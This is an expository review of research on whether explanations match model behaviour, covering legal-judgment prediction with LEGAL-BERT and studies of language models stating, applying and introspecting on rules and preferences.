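Namazov and colleagues examined whether legal experts would accept the reasons that explanation tools extract from a network trained on real judgments. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a language model for legal text, on 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.77 overall and 0.76 for Article 6.

Two tools then picked out the passages behind each prediction. MaRC searches for a small part of the text that preserves the prediction when the rest is hidden, and whose removal weakens it. ISR tries several ways of scoring words, including LIME, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most. The researchers measured how well the passages matched the network's behaviour with two quantities:

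Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(passages only))

Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the passages))

Here p is the network's confidence in its original prediction. After an adjustment that uses a blank text as the baseline, MaRC scored 0.61 and 0.78, ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, and randomly chosen passages scored 0.25 and 0.45. On sufficiency, the first score, ISR was only slightly better than randomly chosen passages.

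For the expert comparison, the researchers took ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8, which protects private and family life. One expert, who knew the outcome, read the facts and marked the passages that supported it. A second expert saw only the passages selected by the first expert and by the two tools, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The second expert judged that ISR's passages neither supported a violation nor were enough to establish one in nine of the ten cases, and reached the same judgement about MaRC's passages in seven.

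Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long stretches of them, which preserved the order of events. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the network's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, and that such systems lack genuine legal grounds for their conclusions.

The first half of this conclusion goes further than the evidence. The network may have relied on poor grounds, or the tools may have described its grounds badly. MaRC's good scores are only weak evidence against the second possibility, because MaRC searches for passages that do well on much the same measures. When the network was given only MaRC's passages, its F1 score dropped from 0.77 to 0.58, not far above the 0.51 for random passages. A third measure, which involves removing the highest-scoring words and retraining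 the network, gave yet another ranking of the tools. The experts did establish, for ten cases, that a lawyer could not use most of these explanations.

For a pensioner network, testing each condition of the rule could show whether the network's rationale was bad or the explanation of it was. No written rule generated the Strasbourg judgments, so the same tests are not possible there. The expert's passages cannot replace such a rule, because they are one lawyer's view of what supports an outcome the lawyer already knew.

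The Article 6 model cannot serve as one either. It is a later interpretation of the Court's case law, and where the two disagree, the Court's decision stands. It also takes factors as input rather than the prose that LEGAL-BERT is given. To test a single issue, somebody would have to rewrite the facts of a case so that only that issue changed, and then ask a lawyer how the Court would have decided the new version.

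## Language models asked to state the rule they follow

Explanation tools could extract only passages, many of them fragments, from a network trained on Strasbourg judgments, whereas a generative language model can generate an explanation of its decisions in full sentences. It is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt. Researchers can have it decide cases, ask it for the rule behind its decisions, and check whether the answer is true.

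### Two ways to check a stated rule

Researchers can compare the rule a language model states with the rule that generated the labels, or with the model's own decisions. As with SHAP scores, the two comparisons can give different results when the model has not learned the intended rule. If a model ignored the distance condition of the pensioner benefit and still listed all six conditions, its statement would match the rule but misdescribe how the model decides. A list of only the other five would not match the rule, but it would be more useful to an official deciding whether to use the model, because it would describe the model's decisions accurately.

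The news site The Debrief describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, stated a rule before labelling objects. On one group of tasks, its labels agreed with its stated rules 96.3% of the time. Yet it recovered the true rule only 44.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a Bayesian statistical model. (The two figures for GPT-4 may not cover the same tasks.)

A stated rule can also fit every example without being the intended one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), which grades the rules that people and models give for abstract puzzles, puts these in a separate category, "correct-unintended". *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a test based on text games, tries to prevent them by requiring that the examples be enough to determine the rule.

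*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether a model's explanations match its behaviour. An observer predicts the model's answers to related questions, once with the model's explanation and once without. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions.

A full check for the pensioner benefit would be to train a language model on past cases, ask it to list the conditions, and run a condition test set for each one. A stated condition would match the learned rationale if the model refused applicants who failed only that condition. None of the following experiments does all of this, but several do part of it.

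### Applying a rule that the prompt states

A model may break its own stated rule because it cannot apply the rule reliably. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tests how well models apply a rule that is given in the prompt rather than learned. The rule is to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying. If Alice reports that the train is late and Bob accuses her of lying, the model should not believe that the train is late. If Charlie then accuses Bob of lying, the model should disregard Bob's accusation and believe Alice. In a single chain like this, the first witness is credible exactly when the number of witnesses is odd.

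A program generates the chain as a graph in which each argument attacks the one before it. The program then works out the answer and turns the graph into text using lists of 474 names and 90 statements. Because the puzzles are new, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The experimenter sets the difficulty by choosing the number of witnesses and, in branching puzzles, the number and length of the chains of accusers that lead to Alice. In a branching puzzle, Alice is credible only if every chain has an even number of accusers, so each chain works like a condition of the pensioner benefit.

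The single-chain test had 2,500 puzzles with up to 25 witnesses. Of the six ordinary models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.3% correct, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o with 72.3%. Both were right about 92% of the time when the first witness was credible, but when that witness was not credible, Sonnet was right 61% of the time and GPT-4o 51%.

In the 2,540 branching puzzles, which had up to 15 witnesses, the correct answer was "no" 91% of the time. Sonnet's accuracy of 86.8% was therefore lower than that of a program that always answers "no". GPT-4o recognised 213 of the 225 credible witnesses but also believed 1,212 of the 2,313 others. (These counts follow from the published scores, whose columns for precision and recall are swapped in this part of the results.)

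Steging and colleagues also read some of the answers. GPT-4o-mini dismissed Bob's accusation because nothing else supported it, although the prompt says to believe witnesses by default. GPT-4o worked through the statements from top to bottom, followed the longest chain and left out a lone accuser. Shuffling the statements makes no logical difference, but it reduced the number of witnesses GPT-4o wrongly believed from 1,212 to about 570. Sonnet's correlation score fell from 48.7 to 32.3 on the shuffled puzzles.

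The instruction could also be taken literally, to mean disbelieving anyone whom another witness accuses, even if the accuser is not credible. But that reading cannot explain the models' main error, which was to believe too many witnesses.

o1-preview, an early OpenAI model designed for reasoning, solved all 75 single-chain puzzles it received. On 262 branching puzzles that Sonnet or GPT-4o had got wrong, it made 22 errors, each time by believing a witness who was not credible. All seven models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the program can generate harder puzzles for newer models.

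The results do not show how models did when a single chain decided the answer. The test does include such single-fail cases, which could be scored separately, since exactly one chain is odd in 75 of the 463 graphs with the answer "no". Steging and colleagues instead plot accuracy against the number of chains for puzzles with 15 witnesses. Accuracy first drops as chains are added and then rises again, which they attribute to shorter chains and to a greater chance that a lone accuser contradicts Alice directly. The problem with the multiple-fail set may also contribute. With 14 accusers, the number of odd chains is always even, so at least two chains independently lead to every "no", and a model can overlook one and still answer correctly.

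### Following a threshold of the model's own

In *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026), the models set the rule themselves by stating, for example, what share of an object's pixels must be red for the object to count as red. They also named the colour of objects in line drawings, after the researchers had coloured between 0% and 100% of each object. A model that states 50% should answer "red" when at least 50% of the object is coloured and "white" when less is. No rule generated any labels, so the model's statement can be compared only with its behaviour. The test isolates the condition well because the coloured share varies while the object stays the same, much as Bench-Capon varied only age.

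GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a typical colour. In one example, it set a threshold of 50%, described an apple as predominantly white, and answered "red". It estimated the coloured share accurately when asked for it directly, so misjudging the share was not the reason. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B all followed their rules less often for familiar objects than for abstract shapes with the same amount of colour. The gap was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 25 and 32 for the rest.

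The stated thresholds also changed with the picture. Qwen3.5-9B's stated threshold was about 30% when the picture showed an uncoloured object and over 60% when it showed a fully coloured one.

Nemitz and colleagues ran the same test on 173 people, and their conclusion that people follow their rules is too generous. People who stated a threshold before seeing the pictures put it at 60% on average but switched to the colour at about 33%. For those who stated it afterwards, the figures were 52% and 26%. At the hardest levels, people's answers matched their stated thresholds only about 30% of the time. That figure rises above 80% only if the researchers replace the stated threshold with the one people actually used. They attribute the difference between the two thresholds to people's known tendency to overestimate coloured areas, but the studies they cite found errors of 10% to 20%, which would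 account for only part of a gap of 26 or 27 points. The comparison of objects with shapes is better evidence that people and models differ, because it made almost no difference to people whether they saw objects or shapes.

### Rules learned from examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a rule from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) used 29 types of rule about short strings of words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The models labelled new strings as true or false. In separate prompts with the same kind of examples, they were asked to state the rule.

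Ordinary strings often fit several rules, so Sherburn and colleagues added 15 kinds of altered input. For instance, "DOG" tests whether a rule about "dog" is case-sensitive. Some alterations isolate one condition of a rule by making only that condition fail. If the rule requires both the word "cat" and a digit, one alteration replaces "cat" with "gato" and keeps the digit. However, the alterations do not isolate every condition of every rule.

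The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the three types of rule that each model labelled best.

| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Choosing the rule from two options | Stating the rule freely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 | 71.9 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-3 labelled nearly as well as GPT-4 but stated the rule correctly in only 7 of 96 attempts, compared with 69 for GPT-4. A statement counted as correct if it meant the same as the intended rule, or if it was a different rule that still described the model's labels on a wide range of inputs. Learning an unintended rule and describing it accurately would therefore not have lowered GPT-3's score.

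Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on examples of the task. On ten types of rule, it now labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly, but it did not state a single rule correctly in 200 attempts. Training it on correct statements of the other rules helped little, as it still scored 0% on seven of the ten. Its labels were also less reliable for some kinds of alteration left out of its training. Accuracy on the omitted kind exceeded 90% for all ten types of rule in one case, but for only three in another.

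GPT-4's success at stating the rule does not prove that it reported how it had made its decisions. The examples were in the prompt when it stated the rule, so it could have worked the rule out afresh. Sherburn and colleagues therefore regard a correct statement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) describes a similar test of Claude Opus 4.6 on tables of numbers. The researchers generated 20 sets of points in a plane, each labelled by a geometric pattern such as stripes, rings, a checkerboard or an exclusive-or. The model received 160 labelled points and, in a single answer, had to label 40 more, explain its rule, and write the rule as a line of code. The researchers then drew the boundary this code produced and compared it with the true one.

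| Predictions fit the data | Stated rule fits the data | Number of tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 6 |
| yes | no | 4 |
| no | no | 10 |

In the four tasks in the middle row, the model labelled points well but gave a wrong rule, so the stated rule would have misled anyone who relied on it. For the other ten failures, the table does not show whether the rule agreed with the predictions, because it compares both with the data. Running the model's line of code on the 40 points and counting how often its labels matched the model's would have shown this. Garnelo and Czarnecki used the code only to draw boundaries, and judged the match by eye. The 40 points came from the same source as the 160, so none were chosen to isolate one part of a rule.

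In a separate experiment, the model labelled a grid of 400 points from 60 examples. Its labels agreed 91.0% of the time with a method that copies the label of the nearest example, and 91.6% of the time with a Gaussian process, which also relies on distance. This suggests that the model may label points by their distance from the examples, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because any two methods that find roughly the right regions will agree on most of the grid. If the model does work this way, a simple formula may describe the pattern in the data without describing how the model reaches its labels.

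The predictions failed on half of the 20 tasks, which is odd because the model received more examples than in the grid experiment. Asking for a rule in the same answer may have made its predictions worse. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) found that models did worse when they had to propose a rule and apply it than when they predicted directly from examples.

Two columns are also very few for a table. Garnelo and Czarnecki spread the same two-dimensional patterns over as many as 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped rapidly as columns were added, while eight ordinary methods stayed level or improved. The model could still find and copy a column that contained the answer among up to 60 others, so it had trouble combining columns rather than reading them. The pensioner data has 64 columns, so in this setup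 the model might well fail to learn who qualifies for the benefit before anyone could ask about the rationale. However, the setup allowed no tools, and a model that can run code could train a decision tree on the table.

### Preferences learned through fine-tuning

If a model learns from fine-tuning and the examples are absent from the prompt, it cannot read the rule off them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this approach with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each option has a score

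U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the value of an attribute, scaled to a common range, and each w is a random weight from −100 to 100. The character picks the option with the higher score. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no help in guessing them.

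The design distinguishes three sets of weights. The target weights generated the choices. The learned weights, estimated by logistic regression, are those that best explain the model's own choices on new pairs of options. The reported weights are the model's answers, averaged over ten prompts, when it is asked how heavily it weighs each attribute. Comparing learned with target weights measures how well the model learned the task, and comparing reported with learned weights measures how accurately it describes its own behaviour.

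The learned weights correlated with the targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models, without this training, scored only 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports contained some information about what the models had learned. The reports were still rough, since at a correlation of 0.54 the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the learned ones.

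The reports improved with training. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to give the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about preferences that the researchers had not instilled also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that models could learn to explain themselves through fine-tuning. A model explained its own decisions better than a different model explained them, even when the other model was more capable.

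The options differed in all five attributes, so no single choice showed the effect of one attribute alone. Regression can separate these effects because the rule is a simple sum. It would work less well for an exclusive-or like the benefit's distance condition, where a single weight for distance would be close to zero.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. They fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and all five learned to make the choices about equally well, with correlations of about 0.9. Only the largest began to report its preferences accurately. The reports from the 4 and 8 billion parameter models correlated negatively with their choices, so these models tended to describe the opposite of their own preferences. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation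 for this.

Even the largest model learned to make good choices before it could accurately report how it made them. In a more carefully tuned training run, its choices correlated with the targets at 0.82 at an early checkpoint, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. Someone who stopped training when the choices looked good would have had a model whose reports were mostly wrong. However, when the model could write out its reasoning first, its reports were not as inaccurate early in training. In Google's Gemma-4, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor.

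The improvement probably came from the model storing the preferences in earlier layers. Removing the fine-tuned changes layer by layer showed that the later checkpoint relied on layers five or six places earlier than the earlier checkpoint did. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that put information into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which had reported its preferences poorly after training on all 40 layers. Its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

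This led to a way of checking reports without reading them. Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each part of the changes made by fine-tuning contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. The two groups overlap too much for the method to determine whether an individual model is untrustworthy.

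An accurate report can also come from a stored description of the character, without the model inspecting how it decides. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise this possibility for the 2025 experiment, whose authors had already acknowledged it. Singh and colleagues count a report as introspection only if the model represents its own internal states and the report depends on information that the input alone does not provide. A benefits office could use an accurate stored description just as well as an introspective report, but the description could become wrong if further training changed only the model's decisions.

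Reporting a preference may also be easier than reporting a step in a calculation. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes a task in which a model looks up two symbols in a table of numbers, subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and looks up the result in a table of colours. The instructions leave out the subtraction, so the model has to learn it from training examples. Models had difficulty putting such steps into words.

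### Rationales that follow a decision tree

In *ReSS*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model to give reasons that follow a decision tree's path, instead of asking it for a rule it has picked up on its own. They first train the tree on a table. For each training case that the tree decides correctly, they record the tests the case passed through, for example "age above 26.5" and "body mass index above 9.625" for a diabetes patient. A general language model turns this path into a written rationale, and they fine-tune a second model on the cases, rationales and answers together. On medical and financial data, this method improved on decision trees and standard fine-tuning by up to 10%.

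Yi and colleagues check the new model's rationales in three ways. They count steps that mention features missing from the case, give wrong values or make false comparisons. They test sufficiency by replacing every feature that the rationale does not mention with "unknown" and checking whether the model still predicts correctly. They also test necessity, which is whether the features in the rationale matter to the prediction. Like SHAP, these tests concern features and do not isolate a condition. All five datasets are real, so there is no known rule to compare the rationales with.

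The method would have trouble with the pensioner benefit. Yi and colleagues motivate the method with a task in which every feature is 1 or −1 and the answer is the product of an unknown half of them. The number of cases needed to learn this from examples alone grows exponentially with the number of relevant features, but the task becomes much easier once the relevant features are known. With two relevant features, the task is an exclusive-or, like the distance condition. If the decision tree missed that condition, every rationale based on the tree would leave out distance.

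Two further steps in Yi and colleagues' method would make this worse. They discard the cases that the tree gets wrong, which would include the few applicants rejected for distance alone. They also create extra training cases by changing feature values in ways that leave the tree's path unchanged, and keep the original label. If the path did not test distance, the program could change the distance for an eligible visitor of an in-patient from 10 miles to 90 and still label the visitor eligible. The new model would then learn from mislabeled examples that distance does not matter. Its rationales could still pass the sufficiency test on ordinary multiple-fail cases, which rarely depend on distance alone.
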